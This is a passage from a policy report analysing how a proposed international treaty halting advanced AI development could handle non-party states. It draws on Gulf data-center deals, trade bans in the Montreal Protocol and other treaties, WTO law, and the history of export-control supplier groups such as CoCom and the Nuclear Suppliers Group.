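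### Companies, engineers and the duty not to assist

MIRI says the draft's duty not to assist banned research should "travel with people and organizations." On this view, an American engineer who joined a laboratory in a non-party country would still be breaking American law, and would risk arrest on returning home or visiting any other member country. MIRI would also discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from traveling to non-party countries. The draft does not say this expressly, and a final text should.

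The United States already has a rule of this kind. In October 2022 it barred Americans from helping develop or produce advanced chips at certain Chinese factories without a license, and American staff at Chinese chip companies began to leave within days. Many had families, property or passports they did not want to lose. A researcher who moved for good and changed nationality would have much less to fear.

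Money could persuade some of the others to stay. MIRI proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would also raise the amount an outsider had to offer to recruit them. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. They estimate that at most tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Paying 20,000 of them $500,000 a year each would cost $10 billion a year, which is small compared with what companies now spend on AI data centers.

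### American data centers in the Gulf

The Persian Gulf has the clearest example of foreign companies building large clusters in a country that might stay outside a treaty. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building the campus's first big project, the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. In November 2025, the US government approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and the Saudi company Humain. Microsoft also has its own data centers in the Emirates.

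One gigawatt would power about 700,000 H100s, which could complete a training run of 5×10^26 FLOP in just over eight days. A completed campus could make the Emirates, which has no chip industry, one of the most important non-parties.

Much would depend on who owned the chips. If they belonged to Microsoft, the American government could order the company to shut them down, delete its models and bring its engineers home. If they belonged to G42, the order would reach only the American companies running the site. G42 might lose technical support, software updates and replacement parts, but it would still have working hardware and could look for other operators. In both cases, the host country could seize the site before the shutdown was complete.

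Members therefore have most of their influence before the chips arrive. They could require the host to accept inspectors, the operator to install remote shutdown switches, and the owner to return the chips if the host refused to join a halt. They could also ship new chips in small batches, so that a host that seized chips would lose future shipments. These measures could fail, but they would be much easier than recovering 700,000 chips from an unwilling government.

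The campuses' one advantage for a coalition is that they concentrate computing power in a few places that satellites can see, under operators that need American goods. If the United States refused to build them, Gulf governments might buy from China or others instead. That risk is a reason to build them, but only under strict conditions and only while the alternative supplier is outside the treaty. If China and the United States both joined, the Gulf states would have nobody else to buy from.

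### Import bans on AI services

MIRI also proposes that members refuse AI services from non-party countries. Otherwise, a company outside the treaty could offer a better model than competitors bound by the treaty and earn the money to train the next one. Members could tell app stores to remove its products, banks to block payments to it, and businesses not to buy from it. The basic method already exists. Italy's privacy regulator ordered a block on DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025.

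Such a ban would hurt a commercial laboratory that needed foreign customers, but it would have little effect on one that was funded by the state or sold mainly at home. Individuals could get around it with software that hides their location, and a downloaded model can run without any connection to its maker. The ban would be most useful for reassuring companies in member countries that outsiders will not take their customers, which should weaken their case against joining.

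### Objections to governing conduct abroad

Many governments object when another country applies its laws to products or people outside its borders. International law lets a state regulate its own territory and nationals, and sometimes conduct abroad that harms it. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice gave states wide freedom to make laws about events abroad, but held that they may not exercise power on another state's territory without permission. The United States could therefore defend a ban on a Malaysian company's rentals more easily than a raid on the company's building.

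States have disagreed about whether a country's law still applies to its goods and technology once they are abroad. In 1982, President Reagan forbade European companies to use American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, even under existing contracts. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality. A Dutch court ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver anyway, and Reagan dropped the ban that November.

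Companies can also face conflicting orders. A 1996 EU law, extended in 2018, forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions. Most large companies left Iran anyway because they valued the American market more. This shows how powerful sanctions that bind foreign companies are in practice, and it is also why other governments resent them.

American officials can answer that a buyer who accepts American technology accepts the conditions that come with it. That argument works for a company that signed a contract on those terms, but it is less convincing for a later owner, or when Washington changes the conditions after delivery. The Bureau's November rule includes claims about the legal status of earlier data center deals, and the law firm Morrison Foerster considers some of those claims "contestable."

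Other countries can copy the method. In October 2025, China announced that foreign products containing even traces of certain Chinese rare earths would need its permission for export, then suspended the rule the next month under a truce with the United States. If the two countries stayed outside a common agreement, each could use such rules to damage the other's chip supply.

A halt treaty would remove much of the objection to one country regulating another's companies, because its members would have agreed to the controls. The Netherlands would restrict ASML under Dutch law and South Korea would restrict its own memory makers, so the United States would not need to regulate either. The objection would remain for companies and people in countries that never joined. Members could more easily justify refusing to supply such a company than prosecuting its managers under laws that the managers'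 own government had rejected.

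## Trade bans on non-parties in earlier treaties

Earlier treaties have banned trade with non-parties, mostly in chemicals and waste. *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023) describes two common approaches to non-parties in environmental treaties. Some treaties direct members to encourage other states to join. Others restrict members' trade with a non-party unless it conforms to the treaty's requirements. Article VI of the MIRI draft similarly restricts trade, but it defines no way for a non-party to qualify for AI chips by obeying the training limits.

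### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The main ones are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. A ton of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, and a factory could move to a country outside the protocol and keep producing them. The negotiators therefore had much the same problem as the drafters of a treaty to halt AI development.

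Their solution was to ban trade in these chemicals with non-parties, as set out in the current text of *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme. Amendments extended the ban to more chemicals. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) gives the ban's dates up to 1995. The date for methyl bromide follows from when the relevant amendment entered into force, as recorded in the ECOLEX database entry *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*.

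| Chemicals | Import ban began | Export ban began |
|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs and halons | January 1990 | January 1993 |
| Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform | August 1993 | August 1993 |
| HBFCs (no known uses) | June 1995 | June 1995 |
| Methyl bromide, a pesticide | By November 2000 | By November 2000 |
| Bromochloromethane, a solvent | By February 2003 | By February 2003 |
| HCFCs, early substitutes for CFCs | January 2004 | January 2004 |
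| HFCs, later substitutes that warm the climate | January 2033 | January 2033 |

Article 4 also covers some finished goods. The parties listed six kinds of product that contained CFCs or halons, including refrigerators, car air conditioners, aerosols and fire extinguishers. The list took effect in May 1992, and parties that had not objected had a year to stop importing these products from non-parties.

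The parties also considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 an expert panel advised against the ban because residues would be expensive or impossible to detect, and the parties dropped the idea. Trager and colleagues' proposal to refuse goods made with the help of AI in uncertified countries would face the same difficulty, because a customs officer can't tell which AI model helped to design a machine part.

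The protocol's 1987 text banned only developing countries from exporting the chemicals to non-parties. Rich countries could still export to them, but from 1993 they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their consumption, which the protocol defines as production plus imports minus exports. A country that made 100 tons and sold 20 to a non-party would have to report all 100 as its own consumption. According to the OECD study, this gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join. Later amendments replaced this rule with a full ban on exports to non-parties.

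A halt treaty could use the accounting rule against smuggling. If it capped the number of AI chips each party could have, it could count any chips that leaked to non-parties against the exporter's allowance.

### An exemption for outsiders that comply

Under paragraph 8 of Article 4, parties may trade with a non-party if that country has submitted data showing that it fully complies with the protocol's controls and the parties' annual meeting finds that it does. The country must also comply with Article 4 itself, which means refusing to trade with other non-parties. Otherwise it could buy chemicals legally and pass them on to those countries.

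Conversely, paragraph 9 treats a member that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical as a non-party for that chemical. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the protocol but only 72 had ratified its Copenhagen Amendment, so the other 91 were non-parties for the chemicals that the amendment added.

The MIRI draft has neither rule. An exemption like the one in paragraph 8 would give non-parties a reason to keep within the training limits, and it would suit Taiwan, whose status is disputed. But it would be harder to administer than the ozone version, because a government can hide a training run more easily than a chemical industry. The coalition would therefore have to insist on inspections, and a country that admits inspectors has already accepted much of what membership requires.

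### What the bans did for membership

The Montreal Protocol achieved universal ratification in 2009, according to the World Trade Organization's guide *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*. Even in 1997, only 24 countries, with a total of about 120 million people, were outside it, and none was a significant producer or user of the chemicals it controlled.

South Korea is the best evidence that the trade bans helped bring states into the Montreal Protocol. In 1990 it made 52% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used, up from 36% the year before, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected adaptation to cost far more than any aid it would receive. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, mainly to markets it risked losing if it stayed out, and it joined in 1992. The threat of a ban on goods made with CFCs may have been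 enough by itself, since the parties never adopted one.

The threat of trade bans was not enough for poorer countries. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990, although the protocol gave them ten extra years to comply. India and China, with nearly 40% of the world's people, said they would join only if they received adequate financial help. The rich countries then set up the Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs of compliance. It started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and donors added $80 million to cover India and China, then pledged another $1.05 billion for 1994 to 1999. Membership grew quickly once the fund existed.

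The OECD study concludes that nobody can separate the effects of the bans from those of the money. It suggests that the fund may have brought in India and China first, and that the bans then gave almost every other country a reason to join, because each new member shrank the market still open to outsiders. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that trade liberalization was associated with faster ratification of the protocol's amendments. This is consistent with countries joining sooner when they have more trade to lose, but the association could have other causes.

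The bans will matter again in 2033, when members of the Kigali Amendment must stop trading HFCs with countries that have not ratified it. The amendment added HFCs to the protocol in 2016, and the WTO guide, written around 2023, counted 50 parties to the protocol that had not yet ratified it.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets stricter trade rules for more dangerous chemicals. It sorts toxic chemicals and their ingredients into three schedules (Rautenbach and Kumar, *Chemical Weapons Convention*).

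| Schedule | Examples | Rule for non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin, ricin, mustard gas | No transfers |
| 2: some peaceful uses, made in modest quantities | Thiodiglycol, used in dyeing textiles | No transfers since April 29, 2000 |
| 3: made in large quantities for industry | Phosgene, used in plastics | Transfers allowed with an end-use certificate |

Even members may buy Schedule 1 chemicals from each other only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A member may hold no more than one ton in total and may not pass the chemicals to a third state. Buyer and seller must both notify the convention's secretariat 30 days before each transfer. The convention gave traders of Schedule 2 chemicals three years to adjust, during which sales to non-parties required an end-use certificate.

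For Schedule 3 chemicals, the non-party's government must certify what it is buying, how much, who will use it and for what. It must also promise that nobody will use the chemicals for weapons or transfer them again.

The certificates would improve the MIRI draft, which doesn't say when the coalition should let a non-party buy ordinary chips. A phone maker in a non-party country could certify how many chips it is buying and who its customers are, as a plastics company does for phosgene, and the coalition could reserve the outright ban for AI chips and chipmaking machines. The convention also exempts retail consumer goods from the Schedule 2 ban, and an AI treaty could sensibly do the same for phones and cars.

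The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade rules had some effect on American politics. While the Senate was considering ratification in 1997, the chemical industry's trade association warned that staying out could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports. The United States ratified four days before the convention took effect. By 2023 the convention had 193 parties. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have stayed out for security reasons, despite losing some trade in chemicals.

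### The Basel Convention

The Basel Convention of 1989 governs international shipments of hazardous and household waste. Article 4(5) forbids parties to export such waste to non-parties or import it from them. The ban both puts pressure on non-parties and protects countries that lack the means to handle the waste safely.

The Basel Convention bans members from trading waste with non-parties, but Article 11 allows it under a separate agreement that requires environmentally sound management. The United States, which signed the convention in 1990 but never ratified it, relies heavily on this exception to trade waste with Canada and Mexico under bilateral agreements and with other rich countries under an OECD arrangement. The ban therefore puts little pressure on the United States, the most important non-party.

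The ban affects American waste more where no such agreement exists. When new rules brought most mixed and dirty plastic waste under the convention in 2021, many developing countries could no longer legally import it from the United States, although some shipments continued.

In a halt treaty, an exception like Article 11 would be useful for Taiwan but risky if a large country could use it to get chips without obligations. The drafters could reduce the risk by requiring any separate agreement to include the same training limits and inspections as the treaty.

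### An AI chip ban under world trade law

Almost every country that might object to a chip ban belongs to the WTO, whose main agreement on goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Article XI of GATT forbids members to ban imports or exports, with a few exceptions. Article I requires a member to treat every other member's goods as well as it treats any country's, and Article XIII requires any restriction to apply to all countries alike. A rule that let Japan buy AI chips but refused them to a WTO member outside the treaty would breach all three articles unless an exception applied.

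Article XX allows measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health." A coalition that believed ASI could kill everyone would rely on this exception. The WTO's Appellate Body made that easier in 2001, when it upheld France's ban on asbestos. It ruled that a government may choose its own level of protection and may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. The coalition would still have to show that the risk exists and that its ban helps reduce it.

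Article XX also forbids arbitrary discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail. The United States once barred shrimp from countries whose fleets did not protect sea turtles in essentially the same way as its own. It lost a challenge to the ban in 1998, partly because it had negotiated seriously with some exporters and not others, but won in 2001 after it had begun accepting comparably effective programs. A chip ban based only on treaty membership resembles the version of the shrimp ban that was struck down. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, which tests each country's compliance, would be much easier to defend, as would the MIRI draft if it included an exemption like the Montreal Protocol's.

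### The security exception

Governments that restrict chips usually cite security instead. Article XXI lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as when the action concerns supplies for a military establishment or is taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations." The United States has long argued that the words "which it considers" let the government taking the action decide the whole matter.

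A WTO panel rejected that reading in April 2019, in a case about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It held that a panel must decide for itself whether an emergency exists, meaning armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. If one exists, the government judges what its security requires, but it must act in good faith, and the measure must be at least plausibly connected to the security interest. Russia won because the panel found that its relations with Ukraine since 2014 amounted to an emergency.

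Later panels applied much the same test but were less generous. In 2020 a panel accepted most of Saudi Arabia's measures against Qatar, but found no connection between Saudi Arabia's security and its failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster. In December 2022 panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminum because they found no emergency of the required kind. Another panel ruled against an American order that goods from Hong Kong be labeled "China," because tension over Hong Kong was not serious enough to count as such an emergency. The United States rejected the rulings against it and appealed to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of new members. Those rulings therefore have no binding effect.

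A ban on chip exports to a hostile government racing to build ASI would probably pass this test. A ban on exports to a friendly country that simply declined to join is much less certain to pass, because the danger might be grave without being an emergency in international relations. Restrictions on ordinary phone chips would be hardest to defend, because those chips have only a weak connection to anyone's security.

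China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, two months after the controls began. It argued that they broke WTO rules on export bans and equal treatment. The United States replied that the WTO is not the place to settle national security questions, and no panel has ruled on the complaint. If China helped lead a coalition to halt AI development, it would be defending the kind of ban it challenged in this case.

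Losing a WTO case would not stop a determined coalition. The winner is usually allowed to raise its own trade barriers in return, but a small country's barriers would have little effect on the United States and China. North Korea and Iran are not WTO members, so they could not bring a case. Still, a ruling against the coalition would help outsiders who called the treaty a cartel. The same arguments would arise over rented chips and MIRI's proposed import ban on AI services, because a separate WTO agreement with similar exceptions covers services.

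A coalition could avoid most of this by asking for a waiver. In 2003 WTO members granted one for the Kimberley Process, under which participants refuse to trade rough diamonds with non-participants to keep out stones that finance rebel armies. A waiver needs the support of three-quarters of the members, but in practice they decide by consensus, so one WTO member outside the coalition could hold it up.

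### If the Security Council orders the ban

A Security Council order would remove most of the legal doubt. Article XXI of GATT has a separate exception for action that a member takes "in pursuance of its obligations" under the UN Charter to maintain peace, so members would not have to prove an emergency. The Charter also prevails over GATT.

The exception refers to obligations, so the wording of the resolution matters. If the Council "decides" that all states shall stop selling AI chips to a country, they are obliged to stop. If it only "calls upon" them to stop, lawyers could argue that this is just a recommendation, and members would be safer relying on the other exceptions as well.

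A Security Council order would also bind chipmaking countries that had refused to join the treaty. However, even the Council's permanent members do not always obey its orders. In 1971 the US Congress permitted imports of chrome from Rhodesia, although the United States had voted for the Council's mandatory sanctions on the country.

### Why a trade ban can make joining worthwhile

A halt benefits countries that don't join as well as those that do, so each has a reason to stay out and let others stop development, which economists call free riding. Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, showed in the 1990s that a ban on trade with non-members can overcome free riding when combined with a minimum participation rule, under which the treaty takes effect only when enough countries have joined. In his model every country joins, so the members never have to impose the ban.

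Suppose ten countries each make a different part of the AI supply chain, and trade between any two of them is worth $2 billion a year to each. Joining the halt costs a country $5 billion a year in inspections and lost AI business. Members don't trade in these parts with non-members. A country deciding whether to join has no plan to build ASI and benefits from the halt either way.

If *k* of the other nine countries have joined, staying out costs the country 2*k* billion dollars a year in lost trade with members. Joining costs it 5 billion dollars a year, plus 2(9 − *k*) billion in lost trade with those still outside.

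| Others already in | Cost of staying out ($ billion) | Cost of joining ($ billion) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 23 | Stay out |
| 3 | 6 | 17 | Stay out |
| 5 | 10 | 13 | Stay out |
| 6 | 12 | 11 | Join |
| 9 | 18 | 5 | Join |

A country is better off joining the treaty only once six others have joined, so the countries could all get stuck outside it or all end up joining. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, describe this as a coordination game, in which each country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. They add that linking trade to a shared benefit produces such a game "at best."

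A minimum participation rule helps countries reach the better outcome. If the ban starts only after seven ratifications, the first six countries risk nothing by ratifying early. The seventh would pay $11 billion a year at first, but it can foresee that the remaining three will then join, since staying out would cost each of them $14 billion and joining only $9 billion. Its cost would then fall to $5 billion, so it should ratify if it values a worldwide halt at more than that.

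The Montreal Protocol had a rule of this kind. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. A halt treaty should likewise require its members to account for a set share of chip supply, because some suppliers matter far more than others. Suppose one of the ten countries made a machine worth $12 billion a year to each of the others, as the Netherlands does on a larger scale with ASML. If that country joined, only three more would need to join before membership paid off for the rest.

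The threat of a trade ban works only if outsiders believe it. Barrett (2008) warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that trade restrictions strong enough to change behavior may lack credibility and legitimacy, since they also hurt the countries that impose them. In the example, a ban on one last outsider costs each member $2 billion and the outsider $18 billion, so the members can afford it. With only three members, each would give up trade with seven countries, and few would expect the ban to last. The threat is more credible for AI in one respect, because members who believe that an outsider's chips could kill them have a strong reason of their own not to sell, though their chip companies may be less convinced.

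### What the AI drafts offer to those who join

An inducement lowers the number of members a treaty needs before joining is worthwhile. In the example, a benefit worth $4 billion a year to each new member would reduce that number from six to five.

The main inducement in the MIRI draft is access to supervised AI chips. Members may buy them and run existing AI models, and the coalition may also approve larger training runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. In its essay on non-parties, MIRI also proposes technical help for lower-income countries and access to the coalition's own computing clusters for socially useful work. Wealthier members would share the costs. Under the November draft, only members of the Executive Council pay for the coalition's regular budget, so a small country would pay only to apply the rules at home.

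The draft lets non-parties rent chips in members' data centers, which weakens the incentive to join. A country that wants AI only for its hospitals and banks could get it that way without joining. Cutting off rentals would increase the pressure to join, but it might also push harmless countries to buy smuggled chips that nobody monitors. It might be better to let non-parties keep renting but charge them more, and give members priority when chips are scarce.

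The shared computing and technical help have only been proposed in an essay, whereas the ozone treaty's fund had a budget and rules. Developed and developing countries each held seven seats on the fund's executive committee, and a vote needed two-thirds of each group. If the United States and China alone controlled the coalition's clusters, a small member would have to trust both of them not to cut it off during an unrelated dispute. A fund with shared control would make the offer more believable. The fund need not be expensive at first, since the $1.29 billion that donors set for the ozone fund through 1999 would buy about 43,000 H100s at 2025 prices.

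### Where the comparison with ozone breaks down

Giving up CFCs turned out to be cheap. American industries had insisted that no affordable alternatives existed, but DuPont, the largest American producer, announced in 1986 that it could sell substitutes in volume within about five years. Some replacements saved money. Texas Instruments cut its cleaning costs by more than $300,000 a year by changing how it made circuit boards. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists other advantages, including strong scientific agreement and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries. Some influential states had reason to act even if no others did.

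A halt treaty can offer its members supervised use of existing AI as a partial substitute for further AI development. The more capable AI is when the halt begins, the more valuable this offer is. It would satisfy a country that wants good medical software, but not one that wants to be the first to build ASI.

The ozone treaty could also survive some cheating. Smugglers moved about 20,000 tons of the chemicals a year in the mid-1990s, and China's consumption of the main CFCs and halons nearly doubled between 1986 and 1994. In 2018 scientists discovered large new releases of a banned CFC and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell after the authorities acted, and the releases delayed the ozone layer's recovery only modestly. If a state outside a halt treaty built an ASI, there might be no chance to correct the mistake. For the same reason, a halt treaty could not give poorer countries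 ten extra years to stop large training runs.

Trade bans are least effective against the countries a halt treaty most needs to stop. In the numerical example, a government that valued its AI program at $30 billion a year would stay out even if all nine other countries had joined, because it would lose only $18 billion in trade. The last countries outside the Montreal Protocol were small or at war and hardly used the chemicals, but the last countries outside a halt treaty could include one whose government had decided that ASI was worth more than the lost trade.

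## What groups of supplier states have achieved

A government willing to lose any amount of trade to get ASI may still be unable to build it if nobody will sell it the parts. Since 1949, states have coordinated their export controls on sensitive technologies through supplier groups, usually without a treaty. The record of these groups shows how long export controls can hold back a determined buyer and how they tend to break down.

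### How a supplier group works

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has 48 member governments, more than any other group of supplier states. Reitmann (2025) explains its procedures in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*. Members agree on two lists of goods. One covers equipment made for nuclear use, such as reactor parts and the gas centrifuges that enrich uranium. The other covers dual-use goods, such as certain valves, pumps and lasers. Each government writes the lists into its own law, and its officials decide whether to license each sale. The group doesn't vote on sales or check how its members apply the rules.

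Suppose Germany refuses to sell pumps to a trading company that it suspects of buying for a weapons program, and tells the other members of its supplier group. If the company then tries an Italian manufacturer, Italian officials should consult Germany before deciding whether to allow the sale. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls this the "no undercut" policy. Without it, a buyer could go from seller to seller until one agreed.

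Members can also stop a sale of unlisted goods if they have reason to think the goods are for a weapons program. They change the lists and rules by consensus, so any member can block a change.

None of this requires the buyer's consent, because each government gives orders only to its own exporters. A halt coalition could therefore use the same method against a country that rejected the treaty. Countries outside a supplier group can also adopt its lists. Reitmann notes that some of the world's largest shipping hubs belong to no such group but have become models of export control.

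Supplier groups depend heavily on their members' good faith. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules are not legally binding, and a member that wants to make a sale can decide for itself that an exception applies.

### CoCom and the communist states

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) restricted Western exports to the Soviet Union and its allies from 1949 to 1994. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes it as a gentlemen's agreement, kept informal because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against the Soviet bloc. Its members were the United States, most other NATO countries, Japan and later Australia. They met in Paris to negotiate lists of banned technology, including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machines. The United States made side deals with neutral suppliers such as Sweden and Switzerland.

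US aid to Western Europe helped hold CoCom together at first. It came to almost $6.3 billion in 1949 but fell sharply after 1955, while Western Europe's trade with the East was growing. The allies soon disagreed over China. During the Korean War they had adopted stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union, under a parallel committee called ChinCom. Britain abandoned the extra restrictions in 1957, and ChinCom became part of CoCom that year.

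Lind and Mastanduno think CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when it kept to a short list of militarily important goods. By the 1970s discipline had weakened, and members were asking for thousands of exceptions a year. The United States set a poor example when the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings. The machines probably helped the Soviets build more accurate missiles.

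The best-known violation came to light in 1987. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, had sold the Soviet Union advanced computer-controlled milling machines. A Leningrad shipyard used them to make quieter submarine propellers, which made the submarines harder for NATO to track. Toshiba Machine had turned Soviet buyers down before, but agreed to sell after learning that French companies were selling them similar equipment. France defended its sale partly by saying that CoCom "did not work very well." A no-undercut rule is meant to prevent one member's undercutting from leading to another's, as happened here.

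American pressure on the allies also caused resentment. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States wanted tighter limits on personal computers, although anyone could buy one in a shop. It also tightened controls to punish Soviet behavior and loosened them to reward it, while its partners had agreed only to withhold military technology. The worst dispute was over Reagan's pipeline ban.

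### How much time CoCom bought

Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet theft and purchases had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Both estimates came from a department that favored strict controls, so they are not independent evidence. Philip Hanson, an economist who studied Soviet imports of technology, concluded more cautiously that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power.

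The Soviet Union obtained much of the technology it wanted despite CoCom's export controls. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were seeking foreign technology, including some 60 at the consulate near Silicon Valley. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet economy was a bigger obstacle than CoCom. Factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk trying new methods. At one chemical plant, managers had British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve to specify "using both hands, three times counterclockwise." By the time Soviet engineers finished copying a Western chip, the West had a better one.

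This last problem would be much smaller for a country defying a halt. The Soviets fell behind because the technology they were copying kept improving. If the members of a halt treaty stopped training larger models, and perhaps stopped making new chips, an outsider would be copying technology that had stopped improving. A delay of two to five years is useful in an arms race, but a halt might have to last for decades. Members would need controls that delayed an outsider for much longer than CoCom seems to have done, or a research ban that kept the outsider from making good use of the delay.

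### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The nuclear controls began with Article III.2 of the NPT, which forbids parties to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is under safeguards. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the IAEA uses to detect diversion to weapons. The article applies whether or not the buyer has joined the treaty, so it affects non-parties through their suppliers' duties.

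The article did not specify which equipment it covered. The Zangger Committee, a group of suppliers, settled the question in two memoranda dated August 14, 1974, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). The committee declared that it was informal and that its decisions were not binding, even though they interpreted a binding treaty.

In May 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and the controls on its suppliers had not prevented the test. In 1975, seven major suppliers began meeting in London, and their meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). One of the seven was France, which could not join the Zangger Committee, an earlier supplier group, because it was not a party to the NPT. A halt coalition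 could likewise admit a chipmaking state to a supplier group before that state was ready to ratify the treaty.

The rules became much stricter in 1992, after inspectors discovered that Iraq had built a secret weapons program partly with imported dual-use goods. Members added the dual-use list and required non-nuclear-weapon states that bought nuclear equipment to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. Before that, a country could put an imported reactor under inspection and keep its other facilities closed to inspectors.

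A halt coalition would face the same choice when selling chips to a non-party. It could require monitoring only for the chips it sold, but the buyer might then move its ordinary work onto them and use its older, unmonitored chips for a banned training run. The 1992 rule suggests a better condition, selling only to countries that let inspectors see all their large clusters.

### Exceptions for India and Pakistan

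In 2008 the NSG exempted India from the 1992 rule at the request of the United States. India agreed to follow the group's export rules, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, separate its civilian and military facilities and open the civilian ones to wider inspection. It kept its weapons and stayed out of the NPT. Critics objected that imported uranium would let India save its own for bombs.

India's promises had some value, but it had waited 34 years and then regained access to the nuclear market without joining the treaty, on terms no other country had received. India was a large customer, and the United States wanted it as a partner against China. A halt coalition would come under the same pressure if a large, friendly country stayed out of the treaty and asked to buy chips.

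China, which joined the NSG in 2004, used a different route to supply Pakistan, another non-party. The rules exempt contracts signed before a supplier had to require full safeguards, and China said that this "grandfather" clause covered reactors for Pakistan. Other members replied that the document China cited was not a supply agreement, but they could not stop the sales. China later built two much larger reactors near Karachi. Russia had made a similar claim about sales to India. Any chip ban that exempts existing contracts should therefore list them publicly and set an end date for the exemption.

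### The Khan network

The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan learned about centrifuges while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s. Pakistan used the designs he took home to enrich uranium for its bomb. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) recounts how the technology then spread to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Khan's network bought parts through trading companies in Dubai and had others made at a factory in Malaysia. Neither the United Arab Emirates nor Malaysia belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

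Pakistan's government blamed Khan alone, which many experts doubt. Whoever approved the sales, one supplier outside the NSG was enough for Iran and North Korea, even though the group kept most of the world's enrichment technology off the market. The equivalent for chips would be a country outside the coalition that had learned to make processors and was willing to share the method.

### Missiles, chemicals and Wassenaar

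The Missile Technology Control Regime, which began in 1987, covers missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Members apply a strong presumption of denial to exports of the largest systems, a rule much like the one in Article VI of the MIRI draft. The Australia Group, which dates from 1985, coordinates controls on the ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. Australia proposed it after Iraq used imported chemicals to make poison gas for its war with Iran.

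The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996 and covers conventional arms and dual-use technology, including chipmaking equipment. It is much looser than CoCom because it has no target countries and each of its 42 members decides whether to sell. A member can make a sale that another has refused, as long as it reports the sale.

China has never belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Russia is a member, and the group's export control lists change only by consensus. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Russia has obstructed updates and used the exchange of information to gather intelligence. In 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan and several other countries got around the deadlock by adopting similar national controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking tools. Countries that agree can therefore act without the group's consensus, but the countries they leave out have no duty to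 adopt the same controls.

### Did the nuclear controls work?

The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) that nuclear weapons spread when sellers of nuclear technology compete, and spread more slowly when great powers organize the sellers into a cartel. Using sources in eight languages, she traced the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. She then compared changes in the market with the number of nuclear-armed states.

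| Period | State of the market, in Gheorghe's account | New nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Open competition | 7 |
| 1975–1990 | NSG, with American and Soviet cooperation | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | Stronger NSG under American dominance | 1 (and South Africa disarmed) |

New nuclear states appeared about once every four years before the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and once every 13 years afterwards. With only ten cases, this is weak evidence that the NSG slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. The rate might have fallen without it, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and American alliances gave many countries less reason to want a bomb.

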